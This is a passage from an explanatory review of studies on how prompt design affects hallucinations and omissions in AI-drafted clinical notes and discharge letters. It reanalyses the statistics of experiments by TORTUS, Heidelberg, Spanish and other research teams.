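These schema notes had few hallucinations even though the model had to fill in every field. The model could enter "NOT MENTIONED", which may be why it avoided the inventions that Usman found with required fields. But no experiment tested the same schema without that option.

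### Changes that made the notes worse

In experiment 5, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into a list of the smallest possible facts, such as "the patient is 40 years old", and then wrote the note from the list. Compared with experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, and minor errors of both kinds also rose. The researchers had expected this method, which they call atomisation, to make the details more precise.

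The note-writing step kept the role, the "life or death" warning and most of the template from experiment 3. The grounding instruction was just as firm, but it now told the model to add nothing that wasn't in the list of facts. If the list was wrong, a model that followed this instruction perfectly would copy the error into the note. The note-writing step apparently had no access to the transcript, so it could not recover a lost fact or work out what a short answer such as "yes, since this morning" referred to. This explanation is a guess, since Asgari and colleagues don't say which step introduced the errors.

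Listing facts first helped in Fox and colleagues' study, but their models used the list to check a finished note for gaps, whereas TORTUS used the list in place of the transcript.

Experiment 16 tested a new method for producing notes from customers' own templates, using the SOAP headings from experiment 8. Major hallucinations and minor omissions both increased. The prompt includes this instruction about allergies: "if none are mentioned just say 'No known allergies'". A model that follows it will make an unsupported claim whenever the consultation did not cover allergies. The same prompt also contains instructions to leave out information that is not in the transcript and to write "NOT MENTIONED" under empty headings.

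Asgari and colleagues don't say how many of the extra hallucinations came from this line. The prompt also dropped the request to be "ultra-concise" and asked for full sentences, which gives the model more room to add things. Still, GPT-4 may have made some of the errors in experiment 16 by following its instructions.

In experiments 14 and 15, the researchers added a second call to GPT-4 after the note was complete. They gave the model the note and the transcript, along with definitions of hallucination and omission rates and a list of common mistakes, such as added diagnoses and advice nobody gave. They then instructed it to rewrite the note, aiming for a hallucination rate of 0%. This step slightly reduced major omissions and minor hallucinations when applied to the prompt from experiment 8. It reduced major hallucinations and major omissions when applied to the prompt from experiment 3.

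The revision step shows that a second call isn't harmful in itself. The result may differ from experiment 5's because the model could still consult the transcript during revision. The revision prompt contained no professional role, but the first prompt did, so this doesn't test the effect of removing the role.

### How much of this could be chance

Asgari and colleagues write that the change from experiment 3 to experiment 8 "significantly improved performance", but they give no significance test. The counts allow a simple one. If both prompts were equally likely to cause a major hallucination, each of the five errors would be as likely to occur in one set of notes as in the other. Of the 32 possible ways to divide the errors between the two sets, 12 are at least as uneven as four against one, so the probability of such a result by chance is 0.375.

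The 95% confidence interval for the effect is also wide, ranging from almost no major hallucinations to about two and a half times as many.

The same calculation for other comparisons gives very different answers.

| Comparison | Error | Counts | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | Major hallucinations | 4 and 1 | 0.375 |
| 3 and 8 | Major omissions | 24 and 10 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 8 | Minor omissions | 114 and 74 | 0.004 |
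| 3 and 5 | Major hallucinations | 4 and 25 | 0.0001 |
| 6 and 11 | All hallucinations | 4 and 3 | 1 |
| 6 and 11 | Major omissions | 61 and 0 | Below 0.0001 |

These figures assume that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A doctor may spend several sentences on one topic, and a note that misses the topic can omit all of them. If this clustering doubled the variance, the p-value for major omissions between experiments 3 and 8 would rise from 0.02 to about 0.09. But both prompts used the same transcripts, so a test that compared the two notes for each patient might be more sensitive. The fall in omissions between the schema prompts and the damage from atomisation are large enough to remain significant after most such adjustments.

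Twenty-five notes were too few to show a statistically significant improvement in major hallucinations over an average prompt. At the study's average rate, a prompt produces about five major hallucinations in 25 notes. Even if a new prompt produced none, the p-value for the difference would be 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers also chose experiments 8 and 11 as the best after seeing the results, which creates a selection problem. Excluding experiment 5, the experiments averaged about 3.5 major hallucinations each. If the other 15 prompts all had that same underlying rate, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would have no more than one major hallucination. Experiment 8's single error may therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to the prompt.

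A standard formula shows how many notes a proper test would need. For two prompts with average error rates λ₁ and λ₂ per note, the number of notes for each prompt is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 0.19 to 0.095 major hallucinations per note requires an n of about 250, ten times what TORTUS used. Detecting a reduction of a fifth, which may be more realistic for one line about the model's role, requires an n of about 1,850.

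A test with 250 notes per prompt is affordable. Marking 500 notes would cost about £5,000, with two doctors each paid £5 a note. Finding enough consultations is harder. PriMock57 has 57 and the collection Yim and colleagues released has 207, so together they would barely be enough. Reaching 1,850 consultations would require real patients' data or newly staged consultations.

TORTUS has been less cautious about the figures. Its summary of the study, *CREOLA*, calls the results "breakthrough improvements in model output" and repeats the fall from four to one. *The Shell*, its product page for a system that checks notes after the model drafts them, advertises a "75% major hallucination reduction" and credits the journal. That figure matches the change from experiment 3 to experiment 8, which came from rewriting a prompt, not from checking drafted notes.

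### Comparison with notes written by doctors

Asgari and colleagues also claim that their best prompts made fewer errors than doctors do. Their figures for doctors come from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022). In that study, five GPs listened to the PriMock57 recordings and marked errors in several notes for each consultation. One was the consulting doctor's own note, though the GPs did not know this. The doctors' notes averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions.

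Asgari and colleagues compare these averages with their own counts of major errors only, but the GPs had counted errors of every severity. With minor errors included, experiment 8 averaged 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, and experiment 11 averaged 0.1 and 2.2. Both experiments are still below the doctors' figures, though experiment 8 is only slightly below for omissions.

Moramarco and colleagues also counted medical facts omitted from the history part of the note, whereas TORTUS counted transcript sentences omitted from the whole note. The GPs disagreed considerably about what counted as an omission, with an agreement score of 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A senior clinician rechecked two of the doctors' notes. One had real mistakes, such as recording that a patient's wife and children were all vomiting when only one child was. The senior clinician found nothing wrong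 in the other, where the GPs had marked conditions that the doctor had inferred but the patient had not stated.

Experiment 17 is a fairer comparison because TORTUS used its own marking system for both sets of notes. Members of its clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts, and these had slightly more major hallucinations than those in experiment 8 but fewer omissions, which were much more common. Experiment 8 had only one major hallucination, so "slightly more" could mean a difference of one or two sentences. The researchers don't report a comparison between the clinicians and experiment 11, which had no major omissions and might have done better.

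TORTUS had a commercial interest in all the results. Its chief executive was an author, and two authors reviewed all the doctors' annotations and scored how much harm the errors could cause. The article discloses that every author worked for the company but declares no competing interests. However, the researchers published their prompts and failed experiments, and nobody could have found the contradictions in the wording without them.

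The experiments also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and TORTUS wrote in 2025 that newer models probably make fewer errors. A newer model might include allergies and smoking without a reminder, which would make the style rules matter less. It might also follow instructions more closely, which would make a line such as the one about "No known allergies" more dangerous.

TORTUS no longer relies on the prompt alone. In a case study for the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), published by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, the company describes a separate system that checks each draft for hallucinations before the doctor receives it.

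## Surgical discharge letters in Heidelberg

In *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (2025), Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues used Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3 model to draft discharge letters for 25 patients of the pancreatic surgery centre at Heidelberg University Hospital in Germany. Unlike TORTUS, which compared whole prompts, they judged individual instructions, including giving the model a role, providing a template and telling it to flag missing information. Their table of which instructions helped is based on letters for a single patient.

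### From hospital record to letter

A discharge letter goes to the patient's general practitioner, among others. Heidelberg's doctors often copy parts of it from existing documents, such as the tissue findings and the list of earlier diagnoses. They mostly write two sections themselves, "Medical history and findings" and "Therapy and course". The researchers had a language model draft these two sections for a doctor to revise. Data protection rules prevented them from using GPT-4, so they ran Llama 3 on their own hardware. They don't report the model's size.

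A doctoral student with a year of clinical experience read each patient's notes, reports and scanned pages and entered the facts in forms. The team converted the entries into short lines, such as "Type of Surgery: Total Pancreatectomy, Open Surgery", and the model received these lines instead of the hospital record. A pancreatic surgeon helped decide what to include. For example, the data listed smoking only for current or former smokers, and height and weight only if the patient's body mass index was abnormal.

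The researchers counted errors against these data, which lacked much of what the doctors knew. In ten letters they checked, the data covered only 54% of what the doctors had written in the two sections, measured in characters. Character count is a crude measure, but no prompt could have recovered facts missing from the input. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, found a similar gap in records from an American hospital's critical care units. They suspect that doctors often decide on follow-up and discharge instructions only when they write the summary, so the earlier notes don't contain them.

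### Nine instructions tried on one patient

The table lists the instructions that the Heidelberg team tried and whether they saw an improvement.

| Instruction | What it told the model | Improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are a ward doctor writing for the patient's general practitioner | Yes |
| Language | You speak only German | Yes |
| Grammar | Pay attention to correct German grammar | No |
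| Goal | Write the two named sections | Yes |
| Length | Write about 2,000 characters | No |
| Section contents | Explain, for example, why the patient had the operation | Yes |
| Relevance | Decide what is relevant and use only that | No |
| Missing information | You can write "MISSING" | No |
| Template | Use these two headings | Yes |

Ganzinger and colleagues found the role and the template particularly useful. They write that the template gave every letter the same two sections, and that the role kept the letters in German and helped with medical tone and factual accuracy.

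Kunz based these judgements on one complicated case, a man with pancreatic cancer who had his whole pancreas removed and spent 18 days in hospital. Kunz assessed how closely the model's letters matched a doctor's letter and how complete, concise, fluent and accurate they were. An instruction got a "yes" if Kunz saw an improvement.

The table therefore records design decisions and doesn't measure each instruction's effect. The researchers give no error counts with and without the role. One letter can show whether the model writes in German or uses the right headings, but not whether a role makes letters more accurate in general. The researchers also treat the language instruction as part of the role, and the role in their final prompt includes a line about correct medical terminology, so even if accuracy did improve, the words "ward doctor" may not have been the reason.

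Nearly half of what the doctors wrote wasn't in the data, so using their letters as the standard could also favor a model that invented plausible details over one that kept to the facts.

### The failed "MISSING" placeholder

The flag read: "If you are missing information, you can use MISSING as a placeholder". The table records no improvement and gives no reason. The model may not have used the placeholder or may have used it in the wrong places, or Kunz may have found that it made the letter worse to read.

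The test also put the flag at a disadvantage. The instruction allowed the model to write "MISSING" but did not require it, whereas TORTUS's prompts told GPT-4 to return "NOT MENTIONED". The template had two broad headings for continuous prose and no separate entries for facts such as allergies, so the model could omit a missing fact without leaving a visible blank. A doctor's letter is also unlikely to contain the word "MISSING", so using the flag correctly would have made the model's letter less like the doctor's letter used as the standard.

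The TORTUS results don't show whether a better flag would have worked, because Asgari and colleagues added their "unknown" status together with new style rules. In Heidelberg, the researchers dropped both the placeholder and the relevance instruction from the final prompt, leaving a role and a template but no flag or grounding instruction. The relevance instruction had been the closest of the nine to a grounding instruction because it told the model to use only the information it had selected from the file. All 25 letters came from the final prompt, so they show which errors remained with a role and a template, but not whether either one prevented any.

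### Errors under the final prompt

Kunz compared the 25 letters with the data and consulted a second author when unsure. The letters had 71 mistakes in total, an average of 2.84 each. The researchers' list of frequent mistakes includes grammar and spelling, so the average seems to include more than false facts.

They used the word "hallucination" for just five statements in four letters. One letter reported that a patient had been slow to get moving after surgery, when the data described timely mobilisation. They found another four vague or misleading statements in three letters. One was that the surgeons had stopped an operation and replaced it with another, when they had converted it to a different type of surgery.

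The paper reports false or imprecise statements of this kind in 9 of the 25 letters. But its detailed counts show 9 statements in at most 6 letters, since one letter had both kinds.

Five hallucinations is also a low count by the standards of other studies, because it excludes the wrong ages and dates that the model gave in many letters. Asgari and colleagues would have counted these as hallucinations. The main errors had four causes.

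| Cause | Typical error | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Absent input data | Wrong date for the first visit | Half of the letters |
| Arithmetic on dates | Wrong age | A third of the letters |
| Unstated rule about normal values | Bowel movements wrongly called pathological | 10 cases |
| Selection of facts | No smoking or alcohol history | About three quarters of the letters |

A group of five doctors and medical students still gave the letters fairly good ratings. Each rated five letters with access to the data, and 80% of their ratings for factual correctness and 60% for comprehensiveness were 4 or 5 out of 5. A letter can evidently get a high overall rating even when it contains several specific mistakes.

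### Absent data and wrong ages

The data did not include the date of each patient's first visit to the clinic. The model often used the date of the first diagnosis instead, although the two dates matched for only two patients. When the researchers supplied the correct date, the model used it, so they plan to add it to the data.

A role or a template can't supply a missing date. The final prompt never asked for the date of the first visit, but doctors' letters often include it, so the role may even have led the model to make one up. A grounding instruction or a firmer flag might have helped, but the researchers tested neither on these letters.

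The wrong ages have a different explanation. The data gave the patient's date of birth and discharge date but not the age, so the model had to calculate it, and some of its answers were wrong by several years. When the prompt stated the current date, the errors shrank to a year at most. Llama 3 could also calculate the difference between two dates correctly when that was its only task. This suggests that the errors came only partly from subtraction, and that the model often counted to the wrong date.

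The way the researchers anonymised the records may have made it harder for the model to get ages right. They moved dates forward by a random interval, so the test patient's data gave his year of birth as 1985 and the year of his operation as 2045. *Date Fragments* (2025), a study of how models such as Llama 3 process dates, reports that the models' internal representation of dates is biased towards contemporary years. A model biased towards the 2020s would get this man's age badly wrong. Nobody has tested whether that happened in Heidelberg, but if it did, the study overstates how often the model would get ages wrong with real dates.

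Ganzinger and colleagues would calculate the age beforehand and include it in the data. That seems safer than trying to improve the prompt. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026), models were generally good at finding a number in a patient's record, but their accuracy on arithmetic ranged from 18.67% to 97.50%. A template with an "Age" heading would ensure that the letter included an age, but not that the age was correct.

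A smaller error was that the model sometimes copied masculine wording from the data into letters about women. To prevent this, the team also suggests adjusting the wording to the patient's sex before giving the data to the model.

### A rule the model didn't know

In ten cases, the model described a patient's bowel movements as pathological although the number per day was normal. The researchers treated one to three a day as normal but hadn't told the model this.

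The study's own rules may have contributed to the mistake. The data were supposed to include a number only if it was above three or if the patient had diarrhoea or fatty stools. A normal number should therefore have appeared only for a patient with one of those symptoms, whose digestion a doctor might reasonably call abnormal. The model's error was to call the number itself abnormal.

Clearer data might prevent some mistakes. Each abnormal laboratory result in the test patient's data had a label such as "elevated", and the list of frequent mistakes doesn't include any misread laboratory values. Labeling the number of bowel movements "normal" would be an equally simple fix. Ganzinger and colleagues instead suggest having the model look up medical literature and guidelines, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

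The final prompt told the model that it was a ward physician, which could in principle have made it more likely to use medical knowledge, but these errors still occurred.

### Facts the model left out

Smoking and alcohol history were missing from about three quarters of the letters, even when the data included them. Height and weight were always missing. The model included previous illnesses in fewer than half of the letters. It left out family history completely in ten letters and included at least part of it in four. The researchers found no consistent pattern in what it kept.

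These figures include all missing information, clinically relevant or not, so they overstate the number of omissions in the strict sense. The model was also instructed not to write the histology section because the hospital's system would add it, which may be why only a third of the letters mentioned tissue findings from before the operation. But the missing weights and smoking histories are harder to excuse, because the surgeon's rules had already limited them to patients for whom they were likely to matter.

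The relevance instruction had failed on the test patient, but the final prompt still left the model to decide much of what to include. The instruction was to give information about the hospital stay that was "relevant for the general practitioner after discharge". Models may not choose this information well. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models, including two versions of Llama 3, on medical trial abstracts, parts of research papers and meeting transcripts. The facts that models kept in short summaries only weakly matched experts' views of what was important. The study did not include patient records, where the match could be better or worse.

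The letters were also short. The model's "Therapy and course" sections averaged 886 characters, against 2,047 for the doctors', though its history sections were slightly longer than theirs. The rejected length instruction specified about 2,000 characters, but the two sections together averaged only 1,584 under the final prompt. The instruction may therefore have encouraged longer text rather than limiting it, and the study doesn't show whether a strict limit would cause more omissions.

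Of the four kinds of error, a template is most likely to reduce omissions. Heidelberg's two headings did not mention smoking or family history. TORTUS's omissions fell after it rewrote its prompts to name such facts, although it made other changes at the same time. The Heidelberg team did not try a more detailed template.

Preparing the data could also help. *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* reports that models wrote more correct and complete summaries when the notes they received had highlights. Someone would still have to decide what to highlight, and Ganzinger and colleagues say that experienced clinicians need to determine which facts a letter should always include.

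### Worked examples and prompts in several steps

The team also tried adding one or two examples, chosen at random from their own patients, to the final prompt. Some versions included both the example patient's data and letter, and others only the letter. In every version the model often copied sentences word for word, whether or not they fitted the new patient. The researchers report significantly more errors than without examples, but give no counts.

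If an example letter says that the patient's wound healed well, Llama 3 may repeat this for a patient whose wound became infected. Other models can make the same kind of mistake. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on artificial tasks in which a nearby example pointed to one answer and the rule in the prompt to another. About a third of the models favored the copied answer.

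Automatic scores can make copying look like an improvement. Rodrigues and Lopes added the same example notes and summary to every prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the simplest version of ROUGE rose from 23% to 31%. But its score on an automatic measure of agreement with the patients' notes fell from 65% to 57%. Both scores rose slightly for GPT-4. A clinician who checked summaries for three patients found GPT-4's more accurate with the example and Gemini's about the same, so adding an example doesn't always make summaries less accurate.

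The choice of examples may matter. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) also generated German letters with locally run models, at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland (*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*). A senior physician picked four good examples for each of three situations: planned chemotherapy, acute heart disease and acute back pain. The median rating for one model, Mixtral 8×7B, rose from 28 to 32 on a scale from 9 to 45 with examples that matched the patient's situation. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) in San Francisco added similar cases as examples because their model had confused past events with the current visit (*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*).

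The Aarau result doesn't contradict Heidelberg's, because the two studies used different models and different numbers of examples, and chose those examples differently. The Aarau ratings also combined accuracy with qualities such as organisation and brevity, and the nine physicians who gave them often disagreed. Burn and colleagues did not count individual hallucinations, so a letter could have earned a better rating for its style while containing a fact copied from another patient.

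Ganzinger and colleagues considered splitting the task into five steps more promising, but again give no error counts. The model first organised the data, then wrote each section, combined the sections and finally checked the result against the data. However, it mixed the letter with remarks about its own corrections, and its last reply didn't always contain the latest version. The team had to write a program to find the letter, which worked in most cases.

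## Rehabilitation discharge reports in Spain

Patients recovering from a stroke or serious injury may spend weeks in rehabilitation, and their discharge reports have to draw on notes from several professions. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompt designs for writing these reports with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using one, ten or twenty prompts. The test covered 20 long and complicated stays in Spanish public hospitals. Two specialists rated the reports from all three designs above the doctors' own, but the differences among the designs were not statistically significant.

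The study compares filling in a template all at once with filling it in section by section. Every design included a role, a template and an instruction not to invent information, so the study can't show whether the role helps.

### One, ten or twenty prompts

The researchers based the three designs on Prompt Canvas, a published framework that divides a prompt into ten elements, such as role, audience, task and format. The role was "specialist in Physical and Rehabilitation Medicine", and the intended reader was the doctor who would take over the patient's care. The shared design also called for strict use of the source documents, and the one-prompt design included the instruction "Do not invent findings, doses, dates, or treatments".

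An April preprint by Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues gives the plainest account of the steps:

- One prompt: GPT-5.2 receives all the instructions together. It analyses the record, puts the events in order, fills in the report template and checks the result.
- Ten prompts: Each prompt produces one section, such as the physical examination, the functional scales or the management plan. The model picks out the relevant data, writes the section and checks it against the notes.
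- Twenty prompts: Each section takes two prompts. The first extracts facts into a schema and attaches the passage of the notes that each fact came from. The second writes the section from the extracted facts alone and may not add clinical content.

In the twenty-prompt design, for example, the first prompt might return the field "walking aid" with the passage "walks 50 m with frame", and the second would turn this into a sentence. In both the ten- and twenty-prompt designs, the researchers joined the finished sections by hand because they expected the model to lose information if it joined them.

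The researchers split the task into ten prompts for two reasons. A long record may weaken the influence of the instructions, and a model may do worse when it has to handle many demands at once. Each prompt gives the model fewer instructions and less to write, but the model gets a shorter record only if someone also divides up the notes, which the researchers don't describe doing. The model also writes each section without seeing the others. It could write in the account of the hospital stay that a doctor stopped a blood thinner, then list the drug as continuing in the management plan.

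Besides using more prompts, the ten-prompt design had a separate check for every section. The one-prompt design included an instruction to report missing information, and the researchers describe no such instruction for the ten-prompt design. It is also unclear which reasoning setting GPT-5.2 used. The preprint says extended and the journal article says standard, although the ratings in the two versions are identical.

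### What the two specialists preferred

The two specialists rated 80 reports, four for each patient, without being told who or what had written them. They gave each report a single score from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). An excellent report had to be well structured, coherent, complete, accurate and fluent, so the score doesn't measure accuracy separately from presentation.

| Report | Mean rating | Median rating | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
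|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.322 |
| One prompt | 2.33 | 2.42 | 0.250 |
| Ten prompts | 2.49 | 2.50 | 0.097 |
| Twenty prompts | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.095 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values for the comparisons with the doctors' reports were 0.003 for one prompt, 0.003 for ten and 0.025 for twenty. Between prompt designs, the smallest p-value was 0.10, for ten prompts against twenty. The correction multiplied each p-value by six, the number of comparisons. If the researchers had planned only the three comparisons between prompt designs, the p-value for ten against twenty would have been about 0.05, which weakly suggests that the extra ten prompts made the reports worse.

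Using ten prompts instead of one may have improved the reports or made no difference. In the researchers' regression, the ten-prompt reports were rated an estimated 0.175 points higher on a four-point scale. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.47. An improvement of almost half a point would be useful, and the study had too few patients (20) to rule it out.

The researchers also conclude that prompting strategy explained more of the variation in ratings than differences between patients, but they counted the doctors' reports as one of the strategies. Their published figures imply that strategy accounts for about 29% of the variation and patients for about 26%. Most of the 29% comes from the gap between the doctors and the AI. Differences among the three prompt designs account for only about 4%, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "high-impact design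 factor" in the article's title.

The doctors had not written to a common template, and the researchers accept that the AI reports' higher ratings may reflect standardisation more than better content. Raters may also have recognised the AI reports by their uniform headings.

Other comparisons of doctors with AI give mixed results. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* covers 120 cases at another Spanish hospital. Primary care physicians gave the AI-assisted reports an average of 8.14 out of 10 and the doctors' reports 7.30. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. Total scores were equal and ratings for correctness were similar, but the doctors' summaries were more complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.

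### Weak agreement between the raters

Across all 80 reports, the two specialists' weighted kappa was 0.354, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.53. Weighted kappa gives much more weight to a disagreement between scores of 0 and 3 than to one between 2 and 3. At this level of agreement, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of only about 0.52.

Agreement was even lower within each type of report, and all four confidence intervals included zero. This could happen if the specialists agreed that the doctors' reports were worse than the AI's but did not agree on which AI reports were best. Kappa also tends to be low when most scores are close together, as they were for the AI reports.

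Both specialists rated every version, so their disagreement doesn't favour any one design, but it makes it harder to detect a real difference between using ten prompts and using one.

### Hallucinations in ten reports

The preprint named the lack of a factual check as a limitation. For the journal version, published in May, the researchers added a small one. They drew ten reports at random, split them into phrases and compared each phrase with the patient's notes. They excluded headings and sorted the remaining 1,190 phrases into three groups:

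- Supported: the notes state it.
- Deduction: the notes don't state it, but a clinician could reasonably infer it.
- Hallucination: the notes neither state it nor allow a clinician to infer it, or it is clearly wrong.

| Report | Reports checked | Phrases | Deductions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 3 | 252 | 55 (21.8%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| Ten prompts | 3 | 488 | 123 (25.2%) | 7 (1.4%) |
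| Twenty prompts | 2 | 153 | 23 (15.0%) | 17 (11.1%) |
| Doctor | 2 | 297 | 33 (11.1%) | 67 (22.6%) |

The ten-prompt design produced the fewest hallucinations, both per phrase and per report. Its reports were almost twice as long as the one-prompt reports but averaged 2.3 hallucinations each, compared with 5.3.

That advantage depends on a single document. The article's text gives median hallucination rates of 1.5% for the one-prompt reports and 1.4% for the ten-prompt reports, but a table reverses them. Either way, two of the three one-prompt reports had hallucinations in at most about 1.5% of their phrases. Together, those two contained at most three of the 16 hallucinations, so the third contained at least 13. One bad report in three could reflect a real weakness of the one-prompt design or chance.

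Because the reports were drawn at random, those checked for each design may also have come from different patients. One patient's confusing notes could then make a prompt look bad.

Surprisingly, the twenty-prompt design had the highest hallucination rate of the three. The preprint had listed a lower risk of hallucination as an advantage of this design, since every extracted fact came with its source passage. GPT-4 also made more errors at TORTUS when it wrote from extracted facts, so separating extraction from writing may itself do harm. But the Spanish figure comes from only two reports, which may not be typical. They averaged 77 phrases, fewer than the reports checked for any other design, even though the specialists' comments on twenty-prompt reports more often concerned wordiness.

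The researchers did not grade errors by severity, so a wrong date for a physiotherapy session would count the same as a wrong dose of a blood thinner. They also didn't count omissions, so the only evidence on missing facts is the overall rating, in which completeness was one of several considerations.

### When doctors know more than the notes

Doctors had the highest hallucination rate, with 67 of 297 phrases, but this doesn't show that they invent more than GPT-5.2 does. The audit counts even true and useful statements as hallucinations if nobody had already written them down. For example, a doctor who has treated someone for weeks may know, and include in the report, that the patient's daughter has moved in to help.

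GPT-5.2 has no such knowledge of the patient. If it writes that the daughter has moved in when the notes don't mention her, the statement can be true only by luck. The same label is therefore a much better indicator of a model's accuracy than of a doctor's.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) also ran into this problem in *VeriFact*, where clinicians checked accounts of 100 American hospital stays against the notes in a public database. Each stay had one account by a doctor and one by a language model. The model had only the notes in the database, but the doctors had also read notes from other wards and clinics and had talked to patients and colleagues.

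The clinicians labelled statements that the notes contradicted or only partly supported separately from statements that were absent from the notes. The Spanish audit puts both kinds in one category, so its 67 phrases could be mostly true but undocumented, mostly wrong, or an even mixture.

Earlier evidence suggests that most hallucinations do not contradict the record outright. Hegselmann and colleagues found 286 hallucinations in doctors' discharge instructions, and only 15 did so. The rest may include facts that nobody documented and changes made just before the patient left.

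Doctors also add undocumented information when they correct AI drafts. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits documented with a commercial AI scribe. They estimate that clinicians made at least one change that the model's input did not support in more than 45% of the notes, but stress that these changes may still be accurate. For this estimate, a language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers confirmed 80% of a sample of 20. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, even before allowing for notes the model missed.

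Doctors' reports are therefore a poor baseline for hallucination rates and risky to imitate. Jeong and colleagues also trained language models on simulated edits to hospital summaries, and the models then wrote more unsupported content. They had learned to add the kind of detail a doctor would know, but had no source for it.

Some of the 67 phrases may still be mistakes, since doctors misremember and copy outdated text. The treating doctors could have identified the mistakes if the researchers had asked them soon after discharge. Outside reviewers find this much harder. In the study by Chung and colleagues, agreement among clinicians was 88.5% for single facts in the model's text but 73.3% in the doctors' text.

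### Deductions

About a quarter of the phrases in the ten-prompt reports were deductions. In a hypothetical case, a patient's notes give a Barthel Index (a score from 0 to 100 for independence in daily activities) of 45 on admission and 80 at discharge. "Made good functional progress" would be a deduction that few clinicians would object to, but "now dresses without help" would be a hallucination, because the total doesn't show which activities improved.

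Separating deductions from hallucinations means evaluators don't have to either count every inference as an error or accept them all. The separation also has a large effect on the comparison, because a strict rule that accepts only what the notes state would count the deductions as errors too.

| Report | Hallucinations only | Hallucinations and deductions |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 6.3% | 28.2% |
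| Ten prompts | 1.4% | 26.6% |
| Twenty prompts | 11.1% | 26.1% |
| Doctor | 22.6% | 33.7% |

The three designs score almost the same under the strict rule, and the twenty-prompt design moves from last of the three to first. The apparent advantage of ten prompts depends on how the reviewers separated reasonable inferences from unreasonable ones. The researchers don't report how often two reviewers would have classified the same phrase the same way.

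GPT-5.2's deductions may not have broken its instructions. The ban covers findings, doses, dates and treatments, and "made good functional progress" is arguably none of these. The preprint also describes a rule to use only the documentation provided, but a conclusion drawn from that documentation could comply with it. A prompt meant to exclude deductions has to say that the report may contain only what the notes state.

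A rehabilitation report without deductions might not be very useful, because the next doctor wants to know whether the patient improved and what help they will need at home, and the notes may contain only a series of scores. The ten-prompt design may have produced many deductions because it used separate prompts for sections such as the diagnosis and the management plan, which require interpretation.

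The next doctor may not be able to tell a deduction from a documented fact. Prompting the model to put the evidence beside each deduction, as in "good functional progress (Barthel Index 45 to 80)", could let the doctor who signs the report check it without searching through weeks of notes.

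## Four smaller studies that changed the prompt

Unlike the Spanish team, which varied how it divided up the work, four other teams varied what the prompt contained. Two of them compared a brief request with a detailed prompt, and the other two revised a prompt after seeing what went wrong. None of the four tested the role, the template or the grounding instruction separately.

### A structured prompt in the US military

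*Prompting Pro Tips! Best Practices for Generating Clinical Narrative Summaries* (Thota, Alt and colleagues, 2026) compared vague and structured prompts for the American military's health service. In October and November 2024, the researchers gave eight language models the same eight clinical scenarios, each with both kinds of prompt. The structured prompt specified a role, a task, a tone and a format. Volunteer clinicians judged whether each summary followed the instructions, was clinically adequate, and contained hallucinations or bias.

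The clinicians found 39% of the summaries from the structured prompt adequate, compared with 9% of those from the vague one. If they judged one summary for each combination of model, scenario and prompt, that is 25 of 64 against 6 of 64, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the structured summaries were still inadequate, and the researchers concluded that none of the eight models reliably produced usable ones. They anonymised the models, so a hospital can't check whether the model it uses was among them.

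The models followed their instructions in 64% of cases with each prompt. So at least 55% of the summaries written with the vague prompt followed it and were still inadequate. This seems to have been largely because the vague prompt didn't specify what the clinicians wanted. The models may also have handled the structured prompt better than the equal rates suggest, since it gave them more instructions to follow.

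The structured prompt also produced hallucinations and bias more often. Length may explain part of this, since a short, unhelpful summary from a vague prompt has fewer sentences that could be false. The format may also have led the models to fill empty headings, and the role may have made them more likely to draw their own conclusions.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the role, task, tone and format all changed together. The four elements that Thota and colleagues name don't include a grounding instruction or a missing-information flag, so it is unclear whether either would have prevented the extra hallucinations.

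### Trial abstracts with and without a list of items

A second comparison of a bare request with a detailed prompt reports more numbers, but for a different kind of document. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a Toronto newsletter that uses OpenAI's models to summarise clinical trials for specialists in general internal medicine. They tested two prompts on 96 randomly chosen abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research articles.

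The bare prompt was "Summarize this abstract", followed by the text. The engineered prompt listed the details to include and told the model to omit any that the abstract did not report. One reviewer compared six items in each summary with the abstract. The table gives the percentage that the reviewer marked as accurate.

| Item | Bare prompt | Engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Study phase | 54.5 | 97.1 |
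| Blinding | 59.7 | 92.2 |
| Sample size | 44.8 | 85.4 |
| Patient population | 91.7 | 97.9 |
| Comparison groups | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Primary outcome | 84.4 | 92.7 |

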